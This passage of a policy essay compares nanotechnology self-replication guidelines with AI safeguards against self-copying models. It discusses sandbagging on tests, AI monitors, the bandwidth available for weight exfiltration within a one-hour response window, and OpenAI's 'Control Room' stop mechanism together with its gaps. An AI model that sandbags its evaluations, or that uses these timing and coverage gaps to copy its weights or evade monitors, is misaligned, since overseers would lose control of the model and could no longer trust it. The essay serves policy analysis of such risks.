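Testing is also less reliable for AI. A company could lie on Foresight's scorecard, but the machine it was scoring could not change its behavior to mislead a tester. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in reality, among its Research Categories. If a model did this on a replication test, its developer might honestly but wrongly report that it was safe to publish.

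AI developers can use AI systems to guard one another, a defense the nanotechnologists lacked. OpenAI uses models to watch other models, and says that one of these monitors detected the September incident. In its August plan, the company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of noticing dangerous activity, and expected them to pause the work if they could not rule out a problem within another 30. In that hour, an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second could carry 450 gigabytes, which is less than half of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight but more than three copies of a 122-billion-parameter one. OpenAI now also trains its most advanced models without live internet access because, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Hugging Face attack showed that sandboxes alone are not enough. However, the monitors are built with the same technology as the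 models they watch, and could share their weaknesses.

### The case against and for the precedent

Critics of the precedent can argue that the Guidelines show only that people will agree to give up what they can't build. The Guidelines' central rule stayed in place while nobody could break it, but as AI companies saw their models improve at replication, they turned thresholds into checkpoints and research topics. The commercial rewards are already large, and if companies can relax a rule when a competitor ignores it, the least careful company has considerable influence over the rest. Published weights can't be recalled, so a single company or country that declines to join can undo the others' efforts.

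A defender would reply that the nanotechnologists' most useful idea was to make machines depend on something outside themselves, and that AI developers have begun to do this for reasons of their own. The clearest example is Control Room, which OpenAI uses for its research models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model must get permission from a central service before it produces an answer. Staff or a monitor can withdraw permission, and the model stops within 35 seconds. If the service fails or an attacker disables it, the software blocks every request until the service is back. BattleBots applied the same rule to its robots. OpenAI expected to extend Control Room from its most advanced models to the rest of its research within days.

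Control Room works only on OpenAI's own software, so a copy of the weights could run elsewhere without permission. OpenAI looks for models running outside the system, but only on its own computers. Still, Control Room is a working safeguard on some of the most capable models in existence, and nanotechnologists had no equivalent. It is also precise enough for a regulator to require of other companies that host their own models, and inspectors could test it by switching off the service and checking that the models stop.

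The defender's second argument is that the companies that would have to agree to a rule might do so. The mirror-life scientists persuaded people who could do the dangerous work, and drew their line narrowly enough to leave useful research alone. A rule against AI systems that copy themselves without permission could be just as narrow, because almost no customer wants such a system. It would leave hosted models, subagents and most open releases untouched. Few companies train the leading models, their leaders already sign joint statements, and several have told governments they want common rules. Foresight asked a field with no products to accept rules for machines it could not build, whereas these companies could work together on the first replication test, using the models they already have.
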